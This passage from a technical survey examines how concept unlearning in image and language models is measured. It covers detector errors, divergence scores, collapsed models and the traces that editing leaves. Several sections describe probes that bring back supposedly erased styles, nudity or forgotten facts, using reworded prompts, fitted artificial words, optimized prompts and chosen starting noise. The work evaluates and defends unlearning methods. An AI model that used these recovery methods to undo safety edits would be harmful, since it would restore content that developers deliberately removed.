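It is also unclear how much of a concept has to be missing for it to count as removed. After one of their edits, Pham and colleagues found that images were no longer recognizable as the video game character Mario but kept some of his colors and textures. They regard this as an advantage because it does less damage to other concepts, but Mario's owner might disagree. A judge that looks for the whole character would give these images a low score, while a measure of colors would give them a high one, so the developer and the owner need to agree before the test on what counts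 as removal.

Styles are especially hard to define. In *EMMA*, four native English speakers matched written descriptions to concepts, choosing from five options for each. They were right every time for objects but only 80% of the time for art styles. Sometimes there is no real example to compare an output with. Pham and colleagues trained and tested edits with prompts such as one for a bushy-tailed fox in the style of Kelly McKernan, who they say never painted one.

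Related concepts also overlap. Pham and colleagues note that "man" and "woman" have faces and bodies in common, so removing one damages the other. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, report that unlearning nudity can stop a model from drawing people at all. The link can also be less obvious, as with Pikachu and bananas, which are both yellow. In Moon and colleagues' tests, the original model drew a recognizable banana in 8 of 10 attempts, but in only 2 of 10 after the method of Gandikota and colleagues had removed Pikachu. A model edited with another method drew bananas in the wrong color.

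This overlap means that a measure can be too broad as well as too narrow. If it responds to anything yellow, the edited model may score lower than a model that never learned about Pikachu, and the divergence will then be above zero even though Pikachu has been removed. If it responds only to a complete and typical Pikachu, the divergence may be zero while the model still draws a slightly altered one.

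### What a detector's errors do to a zero

Suppose a detector has a hit rate s and a false-alarm rate f. If a model shows the concept in a share π of its outputs, the detector will report it in a share

sπ + f(1 − π).

If the error rates are the same for the edited model and the reference, the reported shares differ by

(s − f)(π_edited − π_reference).

If a detector's hit rate is higher than its false alarm rate, it finds no difference between two sets of outputs only when their true rates are equal. A detector that misses 10% of instances at random and has no false alarms would measure a true rate of 2% as 1.8%, not as zero. Random misses matter slightly more in a small sample, because the detector has a 10% chance of missing a single instance. If a perfect detector finds nothing in 1,000 images, the true rate is below 0.30% with 95% confidence. With this detector, the limit is 0.33%.

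Random errors make real differences harder to see. Suppose the reference never shows a style and the edited model shows it in 2% of outputs. With a perfect judge, KL(reference‖model) is about 0.020. With the error rates that Moon and colleagues measured for InternVL2.5 on styles, the reported shares are 4.7% for the reference and 6.3% for the edited model, and the divergence falls to about 0.0022, a ninth of its true value. False alarms also make low rates hard to interpret. In Moon and colleagues' tests on artists' styles, the best edit, Receler, had a measured rate of 3.8%. This is below the judge's false-alarm rate on the art movements, so the style may have been completely absent.

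The more serious problem is that misses may not be random. A classifier that recognizes Van Gogh's style in 90% of cases might always miss the same kinds of image, such as portraits in unusual colors. The classifier found the style in 76% of images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. If that was 90% of the true number, the true rate was about 84%, and the classifier missed the style in about 8% of all images. If an edit then eliminated every kind of Van Gogh image that the classifier can recognize and left the rest as common as before, the measured rate would be zero, but about 8% of images would still be in his style.

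Even that is not an upper limit. An edit might make the Van Goghs that the detector misses more common, and in the extreme case every image could be one of them. The 10% figure is an average over the images used to test the detector, so it doesn't rule this out. Cho and colleagues suggest that edited models may change visual features just enough to avoid detection. The risk is presumably greatest when developers train an edit against the same detector that they use to test it.

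The detector's error rates can also differ between the two models, as *EMMA*'s results suggest. If it finds 90% of instances in the reference's outputs but only 60% in the edited model's, true rates of 2% and 3% both appear as 1.8%. The measured divergence is then zero, although the edited model produces the concept 1.5 times as often as the reference. If the reference never produces the concept and the detector has no false alarms, different detection rates can cause a false zero only if the detector misses every instance in the edited model's outputs.

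To rule this out, a tester has to measure the detector's hit rate on the edited model's own outputs. This is difficult when the edit seems to have worked, because ordinary prompts may produce no instances of the concept to test the detector on. The tester can bring the concept back on purpose, for example with the chosen starting noise that recovered Van Gogh's style from the AdvUnlearn model, and have people label the results. If the detector misses many of the images in which people recognize the style, its zero on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of removal.

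## When the rest of the output distribution has changed

Premise 3 is that changes elsewhere in the output do not carry information about the concept. Edits nearly always change something besides the concept, but this alone does not undermine a finding of removal. If a model stops producing Van Goghs and also sets more of its scenes in daylight, the Van Goghs are still gone. The finding becomes doubtful if the edit has damaged the model so badly that it can't produce much of anything, or if the other changes reveal information about the concept.

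A comparison of complete outputs picks up all of these changes, but it combines them in one number.

### FADE, a comparison of complete outputs

Cho and colleagues designed FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence) to measure how far an edited model Q is from a retain-only model R. For a prompt x,

FADE = E_R[ln(R(y | x) / Q(y | x))] + E_Q[ln(Q(y | x) / R(y | x))],

where E_R averages over outputs of the retain-only model and E_Q over outputs of the edited one. This is the Jeffreys divergence between the two models. It is high if the edited model rarely produces what the retain-only model produces, or if it often produces things that the retain-only model would not.

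For language models, the calculation is direct, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cho and colleagues estimate each average from 100 sampled answers per question. For diffusion models they have to approximate the logarithms:

1. Generate an image with one of the two models.
2. Add random noise to the image at 100 different levels.
3. Have both networks predict the added noise, and record each network's squared error.
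4. Multiply the difference between the two errors at each level by a weight that depends on the level, and add up the results.

The network with the smaller errors generally gives the image a higher probability, because the errors make up most of a bound on the image's log-probability. The approximation assumes that this bound is about equally tight for both models and that their final denoising steps contribute about equally. Cho and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that the models share an architecture and most of their training data. Their argument is convincing for two retain-only models but less convincing for a model after a destructive edit, because part of a high score could come from a looser bound.

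Random error can make either of the two averages negative, so Cho and colleagues take absolute values before adding them. Errors therefore can't cancel, and two nearly identical models will usually score slightly above zero. To find out how low a score can realistically be, they also calculate FADE between retain-only models that differ only in random seed.

### Higher scores after the style has gone

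Cho and colleagues tested four edits on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of single-object pictures in 50 artistic styles. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all the styles to get the original model, and trained retain-only models without Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. They then edited the original model to remove one of these three styles at a time. One of the edits, ESD, is the method of Gandikota and colleagues.

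| Model | Images without Monet's style | FADE, Monet | Images without Van Gogh's style | FADE, Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.4 | 0% | 108.2 |
| ESD | 100% | 180.9 | 100% | 209.4 |
| EraseDiff | 99% | 334.7 | 98% | 327.8 |
| SalUn | 74% | 214.6 | 26% | 216.9 |
| Scissorhands | 77% | 171.6 | 88% | 149.2 |
| Another retain-only model | 100% | 0.27 | 99% | 1.92 |

The percentages come from a style classifier. The original model produced a recognizable Monet every time, yet its FADE was lower than any edited model's. ESD removed the style from every image, but its score was more than double the original model's, and EraseDiff's was roughly four times as high as the original's. For Van Gogh, ESD and SalUn had almost the same score, although the classifier still found the style in 74% of SalUn's images and in none of ESD's.

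George and colleagues also report FADE for eleven methods, averaged over styles. MACE removed the styles from every image but scored 67,370, because it had destroyed nearly everything else, with recognition of general concepts at 1%. Scissorhands scored only 150, even though general recognition had fallen to 30%. EraseDiff scored 287 after removing the styles from only 32% of images. Across the eleven methods, the rank correlation between the removal rate and FADE works out at about 0.1, so FADE is nearly useless for telling whether a style is still there.

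### What a high score means

Cho and colleagues interpret the high scores as evidence that the edits failed. They hold that an edit achieves genuine unlearning only if nobody can distinguish the result from a retain-only model, and by this standard every edit they tested made the model worse than leaving it alone. Yu and colleagues define a similar standard, retrain equivalence, which requires the two models to make nearly the same predictions on any set of test inputs.

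Retraining is consistent enough to provide a target, which is a good reason to take this standard seriously. Retain-only models differed from each other by less than 2, compared with 149 or more for the edited models. A true FADE of zero would also make premises 2 and 3 unnecessary for the tested prompts, because if the complete outputs match, it doesn't matter whether a classifier would have recognized the concept or whether some other feature carries it.

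The argument doesn't work in reverse, however. A high FADE shows that the outputs differ, but the difference may have nothing to do with the concept. In the earlier lighting example, where the two models differed only in how often they used daylight, FADE is 0.368 + 0.511, or about 0.88. If instead the lighting is the same in both models, but the edited model shows the concept in 20% of its outputs and the reference in 2%, FADE is only about 0.45. This is a better score than in the lighting example, even though the edited model now shows the concept ten times as often as the reference.

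Whether a change in the rest of the output distribution matters depends on the goal. An edited model can meet Triantafillou and colleagues' requirement for unlearning a concept and still differ from the retain-only model in many other ways. If the goal is untraining, a high FADE on the complete outputs counts against the edit, whatever the cause.

For Monet, Cho and colleagues' examples support the second reading. The researchers describe ESD's images as neutral in style, which agrees with the classifier's result that the Monets are gone. The score of 180.9 therefore probably reflects a general loss of style, along with some damage to the model. When asked for styles it was supposed to keep, the ESD model produced them in 75% of images, compared with 98% for the original model and 93% for a retain-only model.

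### Collapse as apparent removal

A model that produces only black images passes any test for a missing concept. Language models can fail in a similar way. Cho and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and applied five edits. When they asked about the profession of one author's father, the model edited with gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives" in all 100 attempts. An edit called IHL, which makes the correct next token less likely than an alternative, left the model repeating "the". On the largest forget set, IHL still had a nearly perfect score for forget quality, which is not computed from the text the model generates.

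A retain-only model is trained without the data to be forgotten, so its answers about that data are guesses. Three such models, trained with different seeds, gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. After an edit with DPO, which trains a model to make one answer more likely than another, the probability was about one in 900 million. No edit brought FADE, which measures the divergence between two models' outputs, as low as it is between retain-only models, and it rose during gradient ascent.

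These failures have different implications for removal. "Narratives narratives narratives" doesn't indicate the father's job. The DPO model sometimes replied that the subject was outside its knowledge, but two of its other likely answers identified him as a civil engineer. None of the retain-only model's ten most likely answers mentioned that profession, so this was probably the fact the edit should have removed. Both models were far from the retain-only model, and we can tell only from the examples which one could still give the answer.

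*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* counts an edited model as collapsed if it scores below 70% on the retain set, and 64 of its 234 edited models did. Their average accuracy on the forget set was 30–42%, far below the 77–85% of the retain-only models, so a tester who preferred the lowest forget accuracy would have chosen the most damaged models. The study also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each edited model's predictions and the retain-only model's. Over all the models, a higher divergence went with a larger gap in accuracy (pooled rank correlation 0.36), but this relationship disappeared among the 170 healthy models. The divergence mainly separated collapsed models from working ones, which is useful but doesn't establish whether the forgotten answers remain.

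Image models can also be seriously damaged while still producing attractive pictures. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 17 edits meant to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured removal on 200 prompts, then gave the models harmless prompts that combine several requirements, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The compositional score in the table is an average over eight skills, including color, texture, counting and the position of objects.

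| Edit | Images without nudity | Compositional score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.321 | 17.9 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 18.3 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | 0.312 | 18.5 |
| ADV | 100% | 0.203 | 18.5 |
| Scissorhands | 100% | 0.118 | 49.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | 73.1 |

Four of these edits removed nudity completely, but their compositional scores range from nearly normal to near zero. On a separate benchmark, the EraseDiff model drew a single requested object correctly 5.6% of the time, compared with 92.5% before the edit. Scissorhands often filled its images with repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a trade-off between removal and compositional ability, and the strongest edits tend to do the most damage. ACE and ResAlign-u show that the damage isn't inevitable, although ACE's score for placing objects in the right positions fell by 31%.

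FID is poor at detecting this kind of damage. ResAlign-u and ADV have the same FID to one decimal place, but ADV lost more than a third of the model's compositional ability. FID compares the mean and covariance of image features, which can stay roughly right even when the model leaves out a requested dog or makes it the wrong color.

The ordinary-prompt claim may be true of a collapsed model, since the model doesn't produce nudity when asked. But it also fails to produce unrelated things such as bananas, so its failure to produce nudity isn't evidence that the edit found and removed that concept specifically. The concept may also return as soon as someone repairs the rest of the model, much as the erased celebrities did when Suriyakumar and colleagues trained an EraseDiff model further.

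### Damage where nobody looks

Developers often try to prevent damage by training the edited model on other concepts it should keep. In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that testers usually measure retention on those same concepts. In their example, SalUn removed Van Gogh's style while training on 20 objects, including sandwiches and butterflies, to preserve them. It still badly degraded other styles, such as ink art, and everyday scenes, such as a furnished kitchen. A fair test therefore needs prompts that the developer did not use to prevent damage.

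An average over such prompts can still hide where the damage is. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compares three edits that remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and measures the KL divergence from the original model on a varied set of ordinary instructions. One edit, ELM, changed the output for nearly every prompt, though never drastically. Another, RMU, barely changed most outputs but changed a few radically. The paper's own method, K-FADE (no relation to the FADE score), had an average divergence 40% lower than RMU's but a similar group of radical changes. Some of these were easy to find, since the model responded to simple C programs with non sequiturs.

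Someone checking for removal can learn more from that kind of change than from a slight change everywhere. If a model breaks down only on computer code, for example, they learn something about what its developer wanted to remove.

### Signs that someone edited the model

A retain-only model still produces a style when someone asks for one it has never learned. In Cho and colleagues' tests, these models responded to Van Gogh's name with a consistent but incorrect style, with a lot of blue and brown and wavy patterns in the background. The style was much the same across models trained with different seeds. Models edited with ESD and EraseDiff instead produced neutral images, so anyone who asks for Van Gogh and gets a picture with no style can guess that someone has edited the model. Cho and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, after attempts to hide something that end up drawing attention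 to it.

One weakness of the comparison is that the retain-only models probably also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose original training data would have included Van Gogh's real paintings. Their blue, wavy images may therefore differ from those of a model trained without any Van Gogh data. This doesn't affect the main point, that the neutral images are recognizably different.

A neutral image reveals that the developer targeted Van Gogh's name, though nobody could learn from it what his paintings look like. An artist who objects to imitations would be satisfied if the model responded to her name in the same way. Yoon and colleagues would call this non-disclosure rather than unlearning. They recommend that developers who can't compare their model with a retrained one either justify a substitute reference or state that their goal is the more modest one of non-disclosure.

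Edits can also leave signs in answers to unrelated questions. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) edited four language models to remove hazardous knowledge, then trained a small classifier to tell from a single answer whether the edited or the original model wrote it. Yi-34B was the largest model. After RMU, which scrambles the activations for prompts about the subject to be forgotten, the classifier was right for 96% of Yi-34B's answers to general-knowledge questions. For Zephyr, it was right for only 54% of these answers, barely better than guessing, but for 91% of answers about the forgotten subject. After NPO, which trains a model to avoid the forgotten answers, accuracy for Zephyr was 99–100% on every kind of question, because NPO had degraded all of its writing.

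An accuracy of 96% is possible only if the total variation distance between the two models' answers is at least 0.92, since the best possible guesser is right with probability ½(1 + TV). The edited Yi-34B's general-knowledge answers could therefore almost always be told apart from the original's, although they were fluent and often correct. But Chen and colleagues compare the edited model with the original, not with a retain-only model, and retraining without the hazardous material might also change how a model writes. Their result shows that edits have wide effects, but it isn't evidence that the hazardous knowledge remains.

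*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) gives more direct evidence that telltale signs and retained content are separate problems. The paper tests eleven edits on TOFU to see whether the model had forgotten the answers and whether an attacker could tell its responses to forgotten questions from its responses to other questions. Four edits, including DPO and RMU, made the model forget the answers but let an attacker tell the responses apart. One edit, CEU, left no obvious sign of which questions the developer had targeted, but it hadn't made the model forget the answers.

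NPO passed both tests, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that its effects are visible everywhere, but the two studies probably measured different things. If an edit degrades all of a model's answers, the edit is easy to detect, but the forgotten questions don't stand out. A precise edit like RMU is harder to notice on unrelated questions, so the forgotten ones stand out more. Tiwary and colleagues found that NPO's concealment came with a severe loss of performance on the material the model should have kept.

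For personal data, even the fact of an edit can be sensitive, because it suggests that the data were once in the model and that someone asked for their removal. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) distinguishes deletion that gives people control over their data from deletion that keeps the data confidential, and it describes the second as stricter, in spirit, about indistinguishability. A model that openly refuses to discuss someone may satisfy a person who wants only control, but is much less likely to satisfy one who wants nobody to know that there was anything to delete.

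Sometimes the signs of editing also reveal the removed content. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, warn that an unusual refusal can disclose a sensitive association, such as one between a patient and a treatment, without the model stating it. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely illnesses. The edited model never names her illness, but it refuses to answer questions that mention it and responds normally to questions about the other nine. A concept measure that looks for a stated diagnosis would give zero, but the pattern of refusals identifies the illness with certainty. If the model refused all ten questions in the same way, outsiders could tell that someone had edited it, but not which illness she has.

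### When another change can be ignored

The change depends on the secret in only one of the two versions of the refusal example. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) represents the content to be removed as a variable S, such as the correct answer to a question, and requires that nobody can recover S from the model's outputs or internal values. Cheng and colleagues similarly try to minimize the mutual information between a concept and the generated images, meaning the average amount that one reveals about the other.

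The same idea gives a condition for outputs. Let Y be the model's outputs for all the tested prompts, and let V record the concept values, here which diagnosis (if any) each output states. V is calculated from Y, so the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(S; Y) = I(S; V) + I(S; Y | V).

The first term is the information about S in the concept values, and the second is the information that the rest of the outputs adds. A tester can ignore changes outside the concept if the second term is no larger for the edited model than for a model that never learned the concept. When the model refuses only for the right illness, the first term is zero and the second is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, which is all the information about S. When it refuses for all ten illnesses, both terms are zero. FADE could be very high in either case, because a retain-only model would presumably guess rather than refuse.

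A developer could test the condition for invented facts by training two models on the same data, except that an author's father is a civil engineer in one version and a dentist in the other, and then applying the same edit to both. If nobody can tell the edited models apart by their outputs, those outputs don't reveal which profession was in the data. Training is random, so the developer should also edit several models trained with the same profession and check that models trained with different professions are no easier to tell apart than those. Two models that only repeat "narratives" would also pass, so the developer would need a separate test for damage.

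A developer can't train on an alternative version of Van Gogh, but can approximate the experiment by using the same method to remove several painters' styles, each from a separate copy of the model. Suppose one copy is edited to forget Van Gogh and another to forget Monet. If both produce the same sort of neutral image when prompted with the forgotten painter's name, the neutral images depend on the method and not on the painter. If the Van Gogh images keep thick, swirling brushstrokes and the Monet images keep soft reflections in water, the changed images still carry part of each style, and a zero from a classifier isn't enough to establish removal.

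## Whether the tested prompts stand for all prompts

Premise 4 is that the tested prompts stand for all prompts. A tester may ask for Van Gogh's style in a few hundred ways, but users can type anything. The any-prompt claim is false if even one untested prompt brings the style back.

### Rare prompts in an average

The result of the test is an average over prompts. With total variation as the divergence, it is

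Σ p(x) TV(Q_h(· | x), R_h(· | x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the tester draws prompt x, and Q_h and R_h are the distributions of concept values under the edited model and the reference. A prompt that the tester would never draw has p(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to the average, whatever the model does with it.

Rare prompts add almost nothing to the average total variation. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always yields the concept from the edited model and never from the reference, and the two models agree on all the others. Total variation is 1 for that prompt and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.0001. The measured average KL divergence would be infinite, but only if the tester drew that prompt. A random sample of 1,000 prompts misses it about 90% of the time, and then every measured divergence is exactly zero.

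A small average is still useful for the ordinary-prompt claim. If the average total variation is 0.0001, total variation can exceed 0.01 on at most 1% of prompts. This guarantee gets weaker when users' prompts differ from the tester's. If no prompt is more than M times as common among users as in the test, the users' average is at most M times the test average. But someone who has found the one bad prompt can use it every time, making it 10,000 times as common as in the test. The limit on the average is then 1, which is the largest value total variation can take.

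A claim about all prompts depends on the worst one, which nobody can find by trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

### Reworded questions

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, searched for prompts that make a language model reveal facts it was meant to forget. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these, ICUL and SPUL, add material to the prompt and leave the weights alone. Forget quality is the p-value from comparing the edited model with a retain-only model. For these two methods it fell to 0.006 and 0.001 on the largest forget set, so the researchers didn't test them further. The other four methods, which change the weights, are NPO and RMU, both described earlier; SimNPO, a simpler version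 of NPO; and AltPO, which adds a reward for plausible alternative answers.

The further test used the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. A second language model, which had not been trained on TOFU, reworded each question in eight styles: role-play, appeals to authority, fake system instructions, direct restatement, hypothetical scenarios, multiple choice, structured reasoning and text to complete. When an attempt failed, it revised the wording and tried again. This gave 320 responses per method. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

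| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, all styles | Direct restatement | Multiple choice | Text to complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

Without unlearning, the model leaked in 87.5% of responses. SimNPO scored almost perfectly on forget quality but reduced leakage by only about 13 percentage points. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a summary of the study, distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that resists recovery.

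The rewording may not be the main reason for the gap. Direct restatement barely changes the question, yet it produced more leaks than the average style for three of the four methods. The two scores also measure different things, since forget quality comes from the probabilities of prepared answers and the leak rate comes from text that the model writes. The study gives no leak rate for the original questions, so we can't tell how much of the leakage the rewording caused. If it caused little, the main problem is the concept measure (premise 2).

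Some of the leaks may also be guesses. The study's main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might infer from his surname. In a small audit, one annotator checked ten responses and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, the model made up an architect father and a journalist mother for the same author, and the judge scored the response 0.739. Repeated attempts make at least one such error more likely. If a judge wrongly flagged 20% of false answers, five independent false answers would produce at least one false leak 67% of the time.

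Other leaks are hard to explain as guesses. The AltPO model gave the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award, and the NPO model reproduced a whole sentence of the training text about another author's parents. Both models clearly still contained this information, but the true leak rate could be well below the reported one.

Prompts that reveal leakage in one edited model may not reveal it in another. Gupta and colleagues compared the leakage scores of each pair of methods on the same 320 combinations of question and style, and the correlations were low, from −0.02 to 0.29.

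### Questions in other languages

The study found far less leakage when the 40 questions were asked in German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, without adversarial wording. Of 1,116 responses, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German for all four methods and 5% in Spanish, with no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

This result may support premise 4 less than it appears to, because leaks were counted by a different rule. A response counted as a leak if its word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3, and Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Japanese would share almost no words with them. The study also doesn't report the rate before unlearning. The model learned the facts in English and may already have been bad at giving them in Hindi.

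*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), however, describes studies in which unlearning in one language did not necessarily carry over to others and sometimes reinforced harmful content in them. A developer whose users write in several languages should therefore test each language, with a judge that can read it.

### Four kinds of probe for image models

For image models, Lu and colleagues tested seven edits on the ten objects and three styles mentioned earlier. Three of the edits are described above, namely gradient ascent and the two versions of Gandikota and colleagues' method, ESD-x (which edits the prompt layers) and ESD-u (which edits the other layers). Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new weights for the prompt layers directly, and RECE repeats a similar calculation against inputs that would restore the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to produce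 the concept more often, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that restore the concept and trains the model to resist them.

They used four kinds of probe. The first searches for an input that restores the concept, either by fitting an artificial word to pictures of it or by adjusting the text of a prompt. The second gives the edited model part of a picture, such as an image with the middle missing or one the original model has only begun to generate. The third adds extra noise during generation so that the model can reach images it normally wouldn't. The fourth tracks what the model generates in place of the concept as the edit gets stronger. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the concept, and the last column shows how often it recognized unrelated concepts.

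| Edit | Ordinary prompts | Fitted word | Prompt search | Partly generated image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
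| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven edits look successful with ordinary prompts, and UCE and gradient ascent differ by less than 4 percentage points. That difference grows to about 71 points with a fitted word. The edits that best resist the probes also damage unrelated concepts the most.

No single probe finds everything. The prompt search restored the concept in 7.2% of RECE's images and 6.5% of gradient ascent's, so by that test alone the two methods look about equally thorough. But the fitted word restored it in 58.2% of RECE's images. STEREO resisted both kinds of search, but when the original model did the first 10 of 50 generation steps and STEREO did the rest, about a fifth of the images showed the concept. When the original model did only the first 5 steps, the rate was 3.2%.

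The results for pictures with the middle missing are harder to use because the missing square covers only about 19% of the picture. The classifier recognized the concept in 62–69% of the completed images, compared with 78% for the unedited model, but it may have done so from the part that was already there. The CLIP score of the filled-in part alone is a better measure. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. Lu and colleagues also show a Task Vector model filling in a recognizable *Starry Night*, although the fitted word had not brought the concept back after the same edit.

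For each prompt, the extra-noise probe generates 24 images with different amounts of noise and keeps the one that CLIP rates closest to the concept. A model that shows a concept in 1% of its images would show it at least once in 24 independent attempts 21% of the time, so much of ESD-u's rise from 1.0% to 27.7% could come from the number of attempts. A fairer comparison would take the best of 24 images generated without the extra noise.

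### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

Lu and colleagues explain the differences between edits by distinguishing avoidance from destruction. Avoidance interferes with how the model guides an image toward the prompt, while destruction makes the concept less likely even without a prompt.

The distinction follows from how these models use a prompt. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. The probability of an image y for a prompt x is therefore roughly proportional to

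P(y) × P(x | y)^α,

where P(y) is the probability of the image without a prompt, P(x | y) measures how well the prompt fits the image, and α is the strength of the guidance. Avoidance changes the second factor for certain prompts. Destruction reduces the first factor, which is the same for every prompt.

Suppose the odds that a model produces a Van Gogh without a prompt are 1 to 10,000, and adding his name to the prompt multiplies them by 100,000. The odds are then 10 to 1, so about 91% of the images are Van Goghs. An avoidance edit might stop the name from having any effect, but an artificial word that still multiplies the odds by 100,000 would bring the rate back to 91%. If a destruction edit lowered the odds without a prompt to 1 to 10 billion, the same word would raise them only to 1 to 100,000.

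A zero on the tested prompts is therefore weak evidence about other prompts if the edit works by avoidance. Destruction supports premise 4 much better, because it covers every prompt up to a certain strength of guidance. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing edits rely on avoidance. They point out that models edited with UCE, ESD-x or ESD-u can produce the concept again from the original prompt, with no search for a special input, if they are given visual context or extra noise.

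The fourth probe fits this account. As gradient ascent and Task Vector got stronger, the images tended to converge on one substitute for the concept, as if the model were still being guided toward the concept but could produce only the nearest thing to it. ESD-x and ESD-u gave more varied substitutes. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes. Some edits fit neither category well. STEREO, for example, resists special prompts but not partly generated images.

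Gradient ascent damaged the model, but not enough to explain why it resists the probes. Recognition of unrelated concepts was about 30% lower than with UCE. A loss of that size would reduce UCE's fitted-word rate from 71% to about 50%, but the rate with gradient ascent was 0.6%. The edit must therefore have affected the target far more than everything else.

### Whether the input supplies the concept

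When a probe succeeds, the concept may have come from the input rather than the model. A tester fits the artificial word to real pictures of the concept, so the word contains some information about those pictures. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) describes this technique, textual inversion, as one of several that let users inject concepts into a model from a few reference images. The published version of Lu and colleagues' paper adds a probe in which a classifier trained to recognize the concept steers each step of generation, so the classifier could supply much of the concept.

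Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, make the same objection for language models by counting bits. In earlier work, an optimized prompt of 100 tokens had raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55% on a biology test with just under 1,300 four-option questions. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so specifying the answers the model got right takes about 1,430 bits. A prompt of 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can hold about 1,500 bits, which is enough for all of those answers.

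The prompt had room for the answers but may not have contained them. The earlier researchers had optimized it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers total less than 20 bits. The search also used the original model's activations, but it is hard to see how the prompt could have picked up the answers to more than 1,000 other questions.

Feng, Xu and colleagues also trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test until it had memorized the answers, then used seven questions to optimize a prompt on that copy. The prompt raised the score of the ordinary model, which had not been trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. But guessing would score 25%, so the ordinary model already knew some biology, and the prompt may have helped it use what it knew.

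The optimized prompt may also have helped mainly with the format. In another of their tests, the model scored 53.9% with such a prompt when it had to pick a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. They recommend that testers put as little information as possible into the input and report how much they used.

The objection is strongest for probes that choose the starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed image that the network produces from it. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues worked backward from pictures of six erased concepts in models edited with nine methods. In every case they found noise that reproduced the pictures closely and was not much less probable than the noise for ordinary photographs. For each picture where they looked for several sets of noise, they found at least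 ten that were quite different from one another.

They then tried a picture that no model should have learned to generate. They cut a photograph of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and searched for noise from which a model with churches removed would generate the shuffled picture. After they put the squares of the model's output back in order, the reordered picture's CLIP score for "church" was only 10% below the original photograph's. The copy was poor, and a classifier's confidence that it showed a church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but the noise had still carried part of the picture into the model's output.

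This weakens some of the evidence against edits that had seemed to remove Van Gogh's style. Chosen noise brought the style back in the AdvUnlearn and STEREO models, but some of the style may have come from the noise itself. The noise can't be enough on its own for every model, because the model that Xiang and colleagues edited with their own method stayed at 0%. Similarly, gradient ascent's low rates show that a fitted word or a partly generated image doesn't make every model produce the concept. But these edits push a model away from the concept, so their rates may be lower than those of a model that had never learned it.

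### The same probe on a retain-only model

Running the same probe on a retain-only model would settle the question. If the probe is a fitted word, the tester has to fit a new word to that model, using the same pictures and the same amount of computation. If the probe is a partly generated image, the tester should give both models the same image. Suppose the concept appears in 71% of the edited model's images. If it also appears in about 71% of the retain-only model's images, it comes from the input, and this probe has found nothing that the edit failed to remove. If the retain-only model's rate is near zero, the concept was still in the edited model. A rate of 30% would mean that the input explains 30 of the 71 percentage points but not the other 41.

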